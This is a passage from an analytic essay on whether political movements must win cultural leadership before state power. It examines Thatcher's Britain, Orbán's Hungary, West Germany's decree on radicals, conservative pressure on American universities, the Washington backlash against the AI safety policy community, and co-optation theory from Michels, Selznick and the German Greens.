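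If Hall was right, Thatcher had won consent as well as elections, and surveys should have found voters moving towards her values. In 1984 Bob Jessop, Kevin Bonnett, Simon Bromley and Tom Ling replied in *New Left Review* that he paid too much attention to speeches and newspapers. In their view, Thatcher held together a "two nations" coalition by rewarding people in secure jobs, particularly in the south, at the expense of the unemployed and the poor. A tenant who bought her council house at a discount had a good reason to vote Conservative whether or not she believed in the free market. More than a million households bought their council homes in the 1980s, and unemployment stayed above three million for several years.

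The election results fit this account fairly well. The Conservatives won 43.9 per cent of the vote in 1979, 42.4 in 1983 and 42.2 in 1987, so their support fell slightly in office. In 1983 they won 61 per cent of the seats because Labour and a new centre alliance split most of the remaining vote almost evenly.

Ivor Crewe, a political scientist who had helped run the country's main election surveys, concluded in 1988 that the electorate had not become Thatcherite. When voters had to choose between tax cuts and better public services, they split evenly in 1979, but by 1987 those who preferred services outnumbered the tax-cutters by about six to one. The British Social Attitudes survey showed the same trend. The share of respondents who wanted the government to tax and spend more rose from 32 per cent in 1983 to 54 per cent in 1990, while the share who wanted it to tax and spend less fell from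 9 per cent to 3. In a 1988 MORI poll, 55 per cent preferred a society that provided welfare collectively and 40 per cent preferred one that encouraged people to look after themselves.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the belief that Thatcher changed what people valued and then governed with their consent. Replying to Jessop and his colleagues in 1985, Hall said that he had described an attempt at hegemony and had never claimed that it had succeeded. He could also reply that people give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey. In 1992, after voters had told pollsters for more than a decade that they favoured higher spending, Labour proposed a modest tax rise to pay for it and lost.

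Some opinions had moved before 1979. Crewe's earlier work showed that the share of Labour's own supporters who wanted more nationalisation had fallen from well over half in 1964 to about a third in 1979, and many of them had come to think the unions too powerful. This is the best British evidence that culture changed before the state did. But inflation had reached 24 per cent in 1975, and strikes had closed schools and left rubbish in the streets in the winter before the election, so people did not need think tanks to turn them against the unions. The free-market institutes had reached a few hundred politicians, officials and journalists, which is much closer to Fabian permeation than to Gramsci's war of position.

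The larger change in public opinion came later. In 1989, 61 per cent of British Social Attitudes respondents wanted the government to spend more on welfare benefits for the poor, even if this meant higher taxes. By 2009, after twelve years of Labour government, only 27 per cent did. In 2019 Maria Grasso and colleagues compared British generations and found that people who came of age under Thatcher were more right-wing and authoritarian than the generation before them, and that those who grew up under Tony Blair were even more so. Thatcher reportedly named "Tony Blair and New Labour" as her greatest achievement. Blair had kept most of her union laws, dropped Labour's commitment to public ownership and promised not to raise income tax rates.

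In that order of events, a government changes institutions, its opponents accept the changes, and a new generation grows up thinking them normal. This reverses the order GRECE had taught. It is also compatible with Jessop's argument, since a party that sells public housing and breaks strikes makes the old arrangements hard to restore, whatever voters think of them.

### Hungary under Fidesz

Viktor Orbán set out to change Hungary's culture. His party, Fidesz, won the election of April 2010 with 52.7 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' support. Hungary had been through a severe financial crisis under a Socialist government whose leader had admitted, in a leaked speech, to lying about the economy, so few voters are likely to have been choosing a new culture.

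But Fidesz had also organised in civil society. After narrowly losing office in 2002, Orbán asked his supporters to form local "civic circles", and they formed thousands, many with links to churches. The political economist Béla Greskovits has argued that these circles rebuilt the Hungarian right from below during its eight years in opposition. Hungary is therefore a less pure case of taking the state first than it looks. Fidesz had organised its own side before 2010, but it had not won over the universities, the theatres or most of the press.

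It used state power to deal with those. In its first year it created a media council whose members it chose for nine-year terms, and in 2011 it passed a new constitution with only its own votes. Businessmen close to the government bought newspapers and broadcasters, and in 2018 they gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, which the government exempted from competition review. Mérték, a Hungarian media research group, estimated that about four-fifths of the political news market then depended on money the ruling party controlled. A 2017 law drove Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, to move most of its teaching to Vienna. In 2018 the government stopped recognising gender studies degrees. From 2019 it moved most public universities into foundations run by boards it had appointed, which often included ministers. In 2020 students of the theatre and film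 university in Budapest occupied their buildings for more than two months in protest, but failed to stop the change.

Orbán was open about winning the state before turning to culture. In July 2018, after winning his third two-thirds majority in a row, he told supporters that the task was now to embed the political system in a cultural era. According to GRECE's theory, this was the wrong order, since a government without cultural leadership should achieve little through elections and laws. A strict Gramscian would also have expected the regime to need more and more force.

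For a long time neither happened. Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, the last time with 54 per cent of the vote. It locked up few opponents. International observers called the elections competitive but badly tilted by government money and media control, so the votes overstate consent but do not show that it was absent. The government clearly moved opinion on at least one subject. In January 2016, after months of official billboards and broadcasts against migrants, the research institute Tárki classed 53 per cent of Hungarians as opposed to admitting any asylum seekers, the highest figure it had recorded.

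The system then failed quickly. In February 2024 the president resigned over a pardon for a man who had helped to cover up child abuse. Péter Magyar, a little-known Fidesz insider and former husband of the justice minister, denounced the government in an interview on a YouTube channel outside its media empire. Four months later his new party, Tisza, won about 30 per cent in the European elections. On 12 April 2026, with record turnout, Tisza won a little over half of the national vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded that evening.

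Fidesz may have fallen because it had dominated without leading, but more ordinary causes could also explain its defeat. Polls before the election give some support to the first explanation, because Fidesz did worst among young voters, who had passed through its schools and universities. Thatcher's policies appear to have shaped the generation that grew up under them, whereas Orbán's control of boards and broadcasters does not seem to have persuaded the young, who mostly got their news online. But Fidesz had also been in office for sixteen years, a long time for any elected government. Prices had risen steeply, the economy had stagnated, and the European Union was withholding billions of euros. Voters remove governments for such reasons even in countries where nobody has tried to remake the culture.

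Magyar's campaign is better evidence of what Fidesz changed. He talked about corruption, hospitals and the cost of living, avoided arguments over gay rights, and promised to keep Orbán's border fence. On migration, at least, he judged that most people had come to share the old government's view. On institutions, he promised to break with Fidesz. After the election he called on the president, whom Fidesz had elected, to resign, and announced that he would suspend the state broadcaster's news until it could be impartial. He became prime minister in May with the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had used. Fidesz had protected its appointees with long terms and two-thirds rules, but these protections last only until an opponent wins a two-thirds majority. Governments that try to reshape universities from above, as the Trump administration has done since 2025, also risk giving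 their successors the power to do the same.

### What would settle the order

Thatcher and Orbán both took office before most people shared their outlook, and each won at least three elections in a row. A party can therefore win the state, and hold it for a decade or more, without cultural leadership over a majority. Both leaders did already have a narrower base in civil society. The Conservatives had a mass membership and the support of most newspapers, and Fidesz had its civic circles and allied churches. Both also faced a discredited opponent, which explains much of the rest of their success.

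This result counts against the New Right's version of the claim more than Gramsci's. Thatcher and Orbán did not want to abolish capitalism, so the army, the courts and the owners of property had no strong reason to resist them. Gramsci was advising people who wanted to replace the whole order and could expect such resistance. Of the three parties, only the Italian Communists had that aim, and they had largely given it up by the time they came close to power. Their failure shows that prestige among intellectuals is not enough, even with a large party behind it, but it cannot show what a revolutionary party with broad popular leadership would have achieved, because Italy never had one.

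To test whether culture has to be won first, researchers would have to define cultural leadership without reference to who wins elections. They could measure it five years before each election, for example, by how many people who don't vote for a party agree with its main ideas, and by how much support the party has in unions, churches, schools and the press. With enough parties in enough countries, they could see whether parties that led beforehand won more often, and whether their laws lasted longer after they lost. The second comparison matters more, because Gramsci was mainly concerned with keeping what had been won. If parties that persuaded people first regularly made more lasting changes than parties that took office and then tried to persuade, he would be right about the order, even though many governments have ignored it.

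## What happens when the state acts against the entrants

Gramsci had warned that the state would fight back, and West Germany did a little over four years after Dutschke announced the long march. On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, and the heads of the state governments agreed that the civil service could appoint only people who guaranteed to uphold the "free democratic basic order" at all times. The historian Dominik Rigoll points out that this "decree on radicals" was really a resolution, meant to remind the public of a rule already in civil service law. The authorities began routinely checking applicants to enforce the rule.

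### West Germany's decree on radicals

Fear of the long march was one of the state's motives. *Verfassungsfeinde im Land?* (Hilges and Schnorr, 2020), a study of the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, found that politicians there particularly suspected a "march through the institutions" in education. The state's education minister, Wilhelm Hahn, warned that enemies of the state were turning the young against it in schools and universities. His Christian Democratic colleagues also invoked the Weimar Republic, whose fall they blamed on its enemies' agitation. This was a serious argument in a country where democracy had collapsed forty years earlier, and it was strongest for judges and police officers, who could do real damage in a crisis.

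Baden-Württemberg issued its own rules in October 1973. A school authority that wanted to hire a teacher sent a form to the interior ministry, which passed it to the state's domestic intelligence office. The office searched its database going back at least five years. Ministry officials then considered whether to tell the school authority what the office had found, and in most cases the minister made the final decision. If the authority still had doubts after hearing the applicant, it could not hire him. Successful applicants had to sign a declaration of loyalty.

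Staffing an information stand, handing out leaflets or going to meetings was often enough to raise doubts. In 1980 officials reported someone at the University of Stuttgart for attending a demonstration by a tiny communist party and several similar events, which together seemed to show personal ties to communists. But officials often excused older activities as "youthful sins", and in 1984 the University of Tübingen was willing to give a fixed-term research post to a former activist in a communist student group. The state checked student assistants, theatre staff and even a few cleaners. The interior minister, Karl Schiess, conceded that very few applicants were enemies of the constitution, but thought the state had to check everyone to treat applicants equally.

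By the end of 1990 the state had made 695,674 inquiries. It classed 1,927 of them as having relevant findings, refused 222 applicants and dismissed 66 employees, or roughly one refusal or dismissal for every 2,400 inquiries. The national figures are less certain because each state kept its own records. Hilges and Schnorr give 1.8 to 3.5 million checks, and 1,000 to 2,000 people refused or dismissed. *Parlamentarische und zivilgesellschaftliche Initiativen zur Aufarbeitung des sogenannten Radikalenerlasses* (2017), a report by the German parliament's research service, gives about 11,000 formal proceedings, 1,250 refusals and 260 dismissals. About 80 per cent of those affected were schoolteachers and another 10 per cent taught at universities. The authorities used the decree almost entirely against the left, although it also covered the far right.

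In May 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty and allowed authorities to count membership of a legal party against an applicant, provided they judged his conduct as a whole. The federal government already had doubts. Brandt's successor, Helmut Schmidt, told parliament in December 1976 that general mistrust made people fearful and cautious. From April 1979 federal employers presumed that applicants were loyal and asked the intelligence service only when they had concrete grounds for suspicion. States under Social Democratic governments did the same. Baden-Württemberg kept its routine checks until January 1991, and Bavaria kept them for most of that year.

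The refusals and dismissals were far too few to have stopped a march, at roughly one for every fifty of the 80,000 young radicals van Hüllen estimates. The decree also came too late to keep out many of the students of 1968, who already had university posts. It was effective at identifying open party members, but it offered little basis for rejecting anyone who had quietly left a group some years earlier. Dutschke's march had no membership list, which made its participants hard to identify this way.

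The refusal figures do not measure deterrence, however. Critics at the time said the decree intimidated critical young people, and some graduates must have chosen other careers or stopped going to meetings. If so, the decree kept out more radicals than the figures show, but it also frightened people who posed no danger. A comparison between Hamburg, which abandoned the checks in 1979, and Baden-Württemberg might show whether another eleven years of checking made any difference to the schools. Hilges and Schnorr note that most states still lack the research needed for this comparison.

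Van Hüllen defends the decree, saying it merely reminded people that the public service was not there to support professional revolutionaries. He says the German Communist Party's campaign against "occupational bans" succeeded because so many graduates felt entitled to a state job for life. Courts also rejected the term "occupational bans", because a refused applicant could teach elsewhere. But the state ran most schools, so a trained teacher had few other places to work. The campaign attracted attention abroad, and in 1987 a commission of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found that some of the measures had gone beyond what its convention on discrimination allowed.

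Institutions outside the state also acted against the entrants. In an interview published by GEW Hamburg (2017), the city's branch of the teachers' union, the historian Alexandra Jaeger describes how the large unions expelled members, mainly Maoists, and shared their names with one another. But the teachers' union also persuaded Hamburg's government not to dismiss serving teachers until there was a final court judgment, which could take years.

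### Vogt v. Germany and the apologies

The best-known victim of the decree was Dorothea Vogt, who taught German and French at a state school in Jever, in Lower Saxony. The European Court of Human Rights' *Vogt v. Germany* (1995) sets out her case. She joined the German Communist Party in 1972, while studying at Marburg, and became a permanent civil servant in 1979. A 1981 report called her work entirely satisfactory and said that pupils, parents and colleagues thought highly of her. In 1982 the regional authority began disciplinary proceedings because she had campaigned for the party and stood for the state parliament. It suspended her in 1986, and in 1987 a court ordered her dismissal. The court accepted that she had taught well for years but considered this irrelevant. She then found work at a regional theatre.

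In 1990 a new government of Social Democrats and Greens repealed the decree in Lower Saxony, and Vogt returned to teaching in February 1991 without back pay. The European Court ruled in September 1995, by ten votes to nine, that her dismissal had violated her freedom of expression and of association. It accepted that Germany could demand loyalty from its officials, but considered dismissal disproportionate. It noted that the party was legal, that nobody had shown that she indoctrinated her pupils, and that a dismissed teacher was unlikely to find another teaching job. Vogt and the state government settled in 1996.

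The ruling helped far fewer people than its fame suggests. The Court distinguished between dismissing a civil servant and refusing to appoint one, because the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights had deliberately left out a right to enter the civil service. In effect, the ruling protected serving civil servants but left states free to vet applicants, and refusals had outnumbered dismissals by almost five to one.

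Official regret came slowly. Brandt later called the decree one of his cardinal mistakes, but in 1986 the federal parliament rejected a motion from the Greens to rehabilitate those affected. Lower Saxony appointed a commissioner, Jutta Rübke, to document their cases, and published the results as Rübke (2018), *Berufsverbote in Niedersachsen 1972*. In January 2023 Winfried Kretschmann, the Green minister-president of Baden-Württemberg, published an open letter expressing regret to people whom the state had treated unjustly, though many of those affected would have preferred compensation. Kretschmann had belonged to a Maoist group as a student, and the decree had nearly kept him out of teaching.

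### American universities

West Germany screened individuals but let its universities decide what to teach. American conservatives have tried to change the institutions themselves, first in Florida and then through the federal government.

In January 2023 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, appointed six new trustees to New College of Florida, a public liberal arts college in Sarasota with about 700 students and a left-wing reputation. One of them was Christopher Rufo, who announced that he and his allies were "over the walls". Within weeks the board replaced the president with Richard Corcoran, a Republican and former speaker of the state's House of Representatives. It closed the diversity office, denied tenure to five professors and voted to begin closing the gender studies programme. By the autumn more than a third of the professors had left. The college filled its student places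 partly by founding sports teams and recruiting athletes.

Changing New College took about eight months, rather than the decades a long march takes, but it was expensive. A member of the board that oversees Florida's public universities later put the college's costs at $91,000 per student a year. Corcoran's own estimate was $68,000, still far above the costs of other public universities in the state. Between 2022 and 2024 the college fell from 76th to 122nd among liberal arts colleges in the U.S. News ranking. A new board can dismiss a president in an afternoon, but replacing scholars who leave takes much longer, particularly if few conservatives want to become professors.

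Florida had less success in controlling what professors said. A 2022 state law restricted how they could teach about race and sex. The state's lawyers argued that what professors say in public classrooms is the government's speech, so the government can decide its content. A federal judge, Mark Walker, called this "positively dystopian" and blocked the law in universities that November.

Rufo thinks elected officials should decide what public universities are for, because taxpayers pay for them. He also argues that persuasion from outside has failed for decades, and that professors who choose their own colleagues will never voluntarily admit many conservatives. In his view, the state was never neutral, because federal civil rights rules had helped build the diversity offices he wanted to close. He extended the argument to private universities, which depend on federal research grants and student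 loans. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he wanted to use this money to put them in "existential terror". That July he published the *Manhattan Statement on Higher Education*, which called on the president to write new conditions into every federal grant and loan.

The argument about ownership is strong for public colleges, because voters can remove a governor whose trustees ruin a college but cannot remove a history department that appoints only people who agree with it. The argument is weaker for a private university, because a federal grant pays for a particular piece of research and does not make the government an owner.

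The federal government began applying this kind of pressure in March 2025, when it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University. It said Columbia had failed to protect Jewish students during protests over the war in Gaza. It soon made broader demands of other universities, covering admissions, hiring, transgender athletes and the political balance of departments.

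| University | Federal money at stake | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | About $400 million cancelled | Agreed in July 2025 to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor |
| Brown | About $510 million threatened | Agreed in July 2025 to give $50 million to job training over ten years |
| Cornell | More than $250 million withheld | Agreed in November 2025 to pay $60 million, half of it for farm research |
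| Northwestern | About $790 million frozen | Agreed in November 2025 to pay $75 million |
| UCLA | $584 million suspended | Faced a demand for about $1.2 billion, which a judge blocked in November 2025 |
| Harvard | About $2.2 billion frozen | Sued, and won in the district court in September 2025 |

Harvard's case was the most important legal test. In April 2025 the government told Harvard to have an outsider audit the range of views among its students and staff, and to hire more people in any department where the range was too narrow. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused, although he agreed that the university needed more varied opinions. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had retaliated against Harvard for its speech and had ignored the procedure that civil rights law requires before the government cuts funding. She accepted that antisemitism on campus was a real problem,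 but saw little connection between it and the medical and scientific research that had lost its funding.

The government appealed in December 2025, and in February 2026 President Trump said that he wanted $1 billion from Harvard. The appeal could rely partly on a Supreme Court order of August 2025 in a dispute over health research. The justices indicated, by five votes to four, that complaints about cancelled grants probably belong in a special court for claims against the government. Universities could therefore win the constitutional argument and still wait years for the money. Few laboratories can survive a long lawsuit without funds, which helps explain why several universities settled. Columbia's leaders said their agreement left the university in control of its teaching, hiring and admissions.

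In October 2025 the government tried an incentive instead of a penalty, offering nine universities preference in federal funding if they signed a "compact". The compact required them to freeze tuition fees for five years, limit foreign students to 15 per cent of undergraduates, stop considering race or sex in admissions and hiring, and change or abolish units that deliberately punished or belittled conservative ideas. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sally Kornbluth, refused first, arguing that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone. Six other universities refused, and none of the nine had signed by the November deadline, though New College of Florida, which was not one of them, volunteered to sign.

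Universities have accepted conditions on federal money for more than fifty years, including bans on discrimination, so they cannot object to conditions as such. Their better argument is that the conditions at issue here depended on a department's opinions, and that each new government could then change the syllabus.

If the aim is to undo a long march, the method also harms the wrong people. Most federal research money goes to medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, where 1960s radicals had the least influence. A professor of literature usually has no large grant to lose. The government is counting on university presidents to put pressure on their humanities departments to protect their laboratories. This may work, but it also punishes cancer researchers for hiring decisions they had nothing to do with.

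### The backlash against AI safety in Washington

The AI safety field first attracted this kind of attention in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article, by Brendan Bordelon, reported that Horizon fellows, paid largely with Open Philanthropy money, were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and in influential congressional offices. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, led by Jason Matheny, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

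The critics were concerned about accountability and capture. A fellow who helps to write a bill on AI while a foundation pays her salary may have a second loyalty that voters cannot see. Capture means that an industry or interest group comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Some of the field's allies wanted the government to license the most advanced models, which could protect the companies already ahead. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Critics who worried more about discrimination and surveillance added that the fellows drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

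Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on catastrophic risk or tell them what to work on, and that the fellows answered to the offices that hosted them. Its defenders pointed out that scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and that technology companies employ far more lobbyists. The precedent is good, but scientific societies represent many disciplines with no common programme, whereas Horizon relied heavily on one donor with strong views about AI. Whoever selects and trains the fellows also affects which risks a senator hears about first, even without giving them instructions. But the reports did not show that any fellow had put the donor's interests before those of the office she served.

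In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. He got the job a few weeks later.

According to Leicht, the field had done well in 2023 because politicians knew they understood little about AI. They wanted experts to explain it, and the experts could add their own warnings and proposals. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and they could find out with one online search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill of 2024. Leicht thinks Republicans associated the field closely enough with the Democrats to punish it, but the Democrats did not care enough to defend it.

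The government punished the entrants after the presidency changed hands. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the field had helped to staff, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept much the same technical work and remained responsible for testing models for dangerous abilities in cooperation with the companies, but the government no longer wanted its broader advice.

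David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a technology investor, made the capture argument against Anthropic in October 2025. He accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He had also drawn attention to the former Biden officials working there. Anthropic replied that the main duties in the California law it supported applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it does not settle whether a company should have so much influence over the rules for its own industry. That question applies equally to the companies and investors who wanted no rules.

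By the autumn of 2026 the White House's position had become harder to classify. In mid-September Trump rejected calls for guardrails, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a form of self-policing. People in AI safety had wanted measures such as outside audits for years, but they had wanted the law to require them.

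No American government has vetted AI safety staff the way West Germany vetted teachers, and it has little need to, because a new president replaces several thousand officials and a senator can stop accepting fellows. Permanent civil servants can at least take their employer to court, as Vogt did.

### Openness, discretion and Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then on governance at OpenAI, predicted more of this resistance in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members' strategies tended to increase the community's power, whatever their motives. His examples included the field's fundraising and recruitment, and its habit of favouring people who shared its concerns when giving out jobs and grants.

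Ngo argued that people who believe the stakes are enormous and time is short will almost always see a reason to want more influence. But societies have strong defences against groups that gather power, because outsiders cannot easily tell a group with good intentions from one that only claims to have them. Each success therefore makes others more suspicious. He recommended that the field put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing ways to prevent excessive concentration of power. He also recommended more effort on competence, so that people would want the field's advice as AI became more important.

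One objection is that nearly every political movement, including environmentalists, trade unions and the Federalist Society, tries to raise money and place its people in institutions. Another is that the field's opponents would resist it however modestly it behaved, because its proposals would cost them money. SB 1047 was a public bill debated in an elected legislature, and companies and investors still opposed it fiercely until the governor vetoed it.

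But it does affect what the fight is about. Opponents of SB 1047 mostly had to argue about its contents, such as who would be liable for harm and what would happen to freely released models. Horizon's critics could win an audience without discussing any particular policy, because their story was about how the fellows had arrived. Ngo's argument explains the attacks on Horizon well, but it explains the opposition to SB 1047 less well, since people with money at stake do not need to suspect a hidden plan to oppose a bill.

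Discretion protects individuals for a time. The West German authorities caught teachers like Vogt who stood for election under their party's name, but missed people who kept quiet. Discretion harms the movement later, when somebody else reveals the connection and every other appointment begins to look like part of a scheme. The AI safety field was never very secretive. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and 80,000 Hours published its career advice. But a voter could not be expected to trace a congressional aide's salary through two organisations, and a journalist who did so could present public information as a discovery.

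Ngo and Leicht would probably disagree about what to do next. Leicht wants the field to save its political capital for the fights that matter most, and to change its actual proposals if it hopes to win over Republicans. He thinks renaming safety "security" would fool nobody who recognised the same person making the same argument. Ngo advises the field to want less political capital in the first place. Some practical steps fit both approaches, such as finding several unrelated funders for a fellowship, placing fellows with both parties and stating on the first day who pays them. But a hostile administration can also use a published list of fellows and funders to see exactly whom to exclude.

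## Whether institutions change the people who enter them

West Germany turned away perhaps 1,250 applicants under the decree on radicals but hired far more people with a similar past. A movement can still lose the people who were hired if the job changes what they want. Gramsci's concept of trasformismo covers leaders whom a government deliberately wins over. Most entrants never get such an offer but may still change.

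Suppose an engineer joins an AI company because she wants it to be more careful. The company picked her from several candidates and probably preferred someone easy to work with. It promotes people who finish projects, so those who often object tend to stay junior. After a few years, she needs her salary to pay her mortgage, and her savings depend on the company's share price. She has lunch every day with intelligent, decent people who think the company is doing good. If she rises far enough, she becomes responsible for whether the company survives and learns how much it spends on each safeguard.

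Selection and promotion can make a movement's entrants look more moderate without changing anyone's mind, because the stubborn ones never get in, stay in junior posts or leave. Income, colleagues and responsibility can change the entrants' own views. Someone whose views have not changed may also act differently in office because she has different options there. In each case, an outsider sees a former radical approving something she would once have protested against.

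### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German sociologist and pupil of Max Weber, wrote the classic account of how this happens, published in 1911 and known in English as *Political Parties*. He belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He studied the party because it was the hardest case for his argument. It had about a million members, elected its officials and promised to make the German state democratic. He thought that if a few people ruled even this party, a few people would rule any large organisation.

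*Oligarchy*, an excerpt from Michels's book, begins with movements small enough to control their leaders. Among Italian farm labourers, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authority signed by every member to negotiate wages. The German party's early local agents kept their ordinary jobs and earned little or nothing from politics. But ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every dispute. As the work grew, it needed people who knew labour law, could write a good letter and had time to travel, so the party began to pay full-time officials.

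From 1906 the party also ran a school in Berlin to train people who wanted posts in the party or the unions. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got a job in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Those who went back tended to resent the party. Michels thought such schools created a caste of cadets and widened the distance between leaders and members, though nobody intended this.

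Party members could in theory dismiss a leader at any time, but in practice they had nobody else who knew the work. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's parliament resigned after the party's members disagreed with them about a general strike. All but three won their seats back. Michels thought that leaders who offered to resign like this seemed to submit to their followers but were really showing that the followers could not do without them.

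Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, explains how party officials changed. A worker who became an official no longer lived like a worker, and his children grew up in middle-class homes. Because his living came from the party, he put its survival ahead of its members' wishes and its programme. Michels believed that such officials meant well and were not corrupt, but that the party had gradually become an end in itself for them. He later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, when they might have lost their organisations by resisting.

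Michels called his conclusion the iron law of oligarchy, but it is weaker than a law. Weber raised most of the good objections in a letter in December 1910, after reading an advance copy. Michels knew the party mainly from Marburg, a small university town where many members were craftsmen, and the printers among them deferred to educated men. Workers in big cities were more defiant. Weber also denied that power always makes people conservative, and gave the Jacobins as a counterexample. Drochon adds that the members may never have wanted a revolution. If most of them wanted higher wages and shorter hours, officials who pursued those goals were doing what the members wanted, and only the party's programme was revolutionary.

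That last objection matters for every case in this section, because judging how far leaders have drifted requires knowing where their followers stood. But it leaves Michels's account of the officials mostly intact. According to the encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert*, he was dissatisfied with explanations that relied on leaders' motives and instead emphasised the constraints they faced. If he was right, a movement gains little by choosing more sincere people. Michels wrote that socialists often sincerely believed new politicians would keep faith better than the last, which he considered an illusion.

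### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, studied what happens when an organisation takes in outsiders, whereas Michels had studied people who rose inside their own movement. Selznick's case was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity, improve farming and protect the land in a poor region of the American South. The TVA had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, and its directors announced that it would work through local institutions, a policy they called "grass roots" democracy.

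In practice the TVA handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their network of county advisers, who had close ties to the better-off farmers and their national lobby. These allies defended the TVA in Washington. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) summarises Selznick's findings in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that the alliance enabled the TVA to survive long enough to develop its electricity business, but that the TVA also came to defend a fairly prosperous group of farmers and oppose conservation policies it was originally meant to promote.

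Selznick called this **co-optation**, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or decisions to protect itself from a threat. He distinguished two forms. In the first, the farm colleges had power of their own, so the TVA had to let them shape its policy, usually without admitting it. In the second, the TVA set up or recruited local voluntary associations, which had little power, and gave them a visible role. Selznick wrote that these groups shared the burdens of power "rather than power itself" (quoted in a Loyola University Chicago account of the dams).

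Selznick's two forms of co-optation suggest when entrants will change an institution and when it will merely use them. The farm colleges, which could have hurt the TVA by withdrawing, got much of what they wanted. The local associations had no such power and got little in return for lending the TVA their good name. Selznick's account is more useful than Michels's law because it allows for both results and gives a reason for each.

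A later history, *Power Plays*, re-examines Selznick's book and explains the TVA's early years by ruthless domination and conflicts over the New Deal. On that reading, the TVA changed because the conservationists lost a fight, not simply because its ideals wore away. Both accounts can be true, since staff may find it easier to adapt to an ally after the colleagues who disliked him have lost.

### The German Greens, 1983–1999

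Many founders of the German Greens feared the process that Michels had described and wrote rules to prevent it. The party entered the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, in March 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote and 27 seats. Its deputies were to hand their seats to successors after two years. They could keep only about a skilled worker's wage and had to give the rest of their pay to environmental projects. Nobody could hold a party office and a parliamentary seat at once.

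The rules directly targeted income and long tenure, and they mostly failed. Deputies had to leave just as they had learned how the budget committee worked. Petra Kelly, the party's most famous member, refused to give up her seat in 1985. The Greens soon abandoned the two-year rule and in 1991 dropped rotation altogether. Michels would have predicted this, since he argued that members cannot replace an expert at short notice, regardless of their rules.

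Particular events mattered as well as the general process. In the election of December 1990 the western Greens won only 4.8 per cent and lost all their seats. The party's "realists", who wanted to govern with the Social Democrats, blamed its "fundamentalists", who did not. Jutta Ditfurth, a leading fundamentalist, left with many of her allies in 1991. Their departure was part of the reason the party that returned to the Bundestag in 1994 was more moderate.

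The Greens had been in Gerhard Schröder's government for five months, with Joschka Fischer as foreign minister, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces driving Albanians out of Kosovo. German aircraft took part, in Germany's first combat mission since 1945. Non-violence was one of the four principles in the Greens' founding programme of 1980. At a party conference in Bielefeld that May, a protester hit Fischer with a bag of red paint, bursting his eardrum. Fischer told the delegates he had learned two things from German history, never again war and never again Auschwitz, and that in Kosovo they conflicted. The delegates voted 444 to 318 for the leadership's motion, which asked only for a temporary pause in the bombing, and rejected an unconditional halt.

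Responsibility for the government's survival clearly played a part in this, since a vote for an immediate halt would probably have ended the coalition after seven months. But Fischer had changed his mind earlier. In 1995, after Bosnian Serb troops murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, he wrote an open letter asking his party whether pacifists could accept the victory of brute force. The Greens were then in opposition and had no ministry to protect. He had never been much of a pacifist either, having fought policemen in the streets of Frankfurt in the 1970s. Srebrenica therefore explains Fischer's argument better than his office does, but so many delegates who disliked the argument voted with him because the party was in government.

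In return for staying, the Greens gained a good deal. In June 2000 the government agreed with the electricity companies to close Germany's nuclear power stations, each after an average of about 32 years of operation, and a 2002 law made this binding. The founders had wanted the reactors shut at once. The government also guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, made it easier for immigrants' children to become citizens, and introduced registered partnerships for gay couples. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and set a final date of 2022. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Fukushima probably saved the policy, but it did so partly because the Greens and the protest movement behind them had already made nuclear power so unpopular in Germany.

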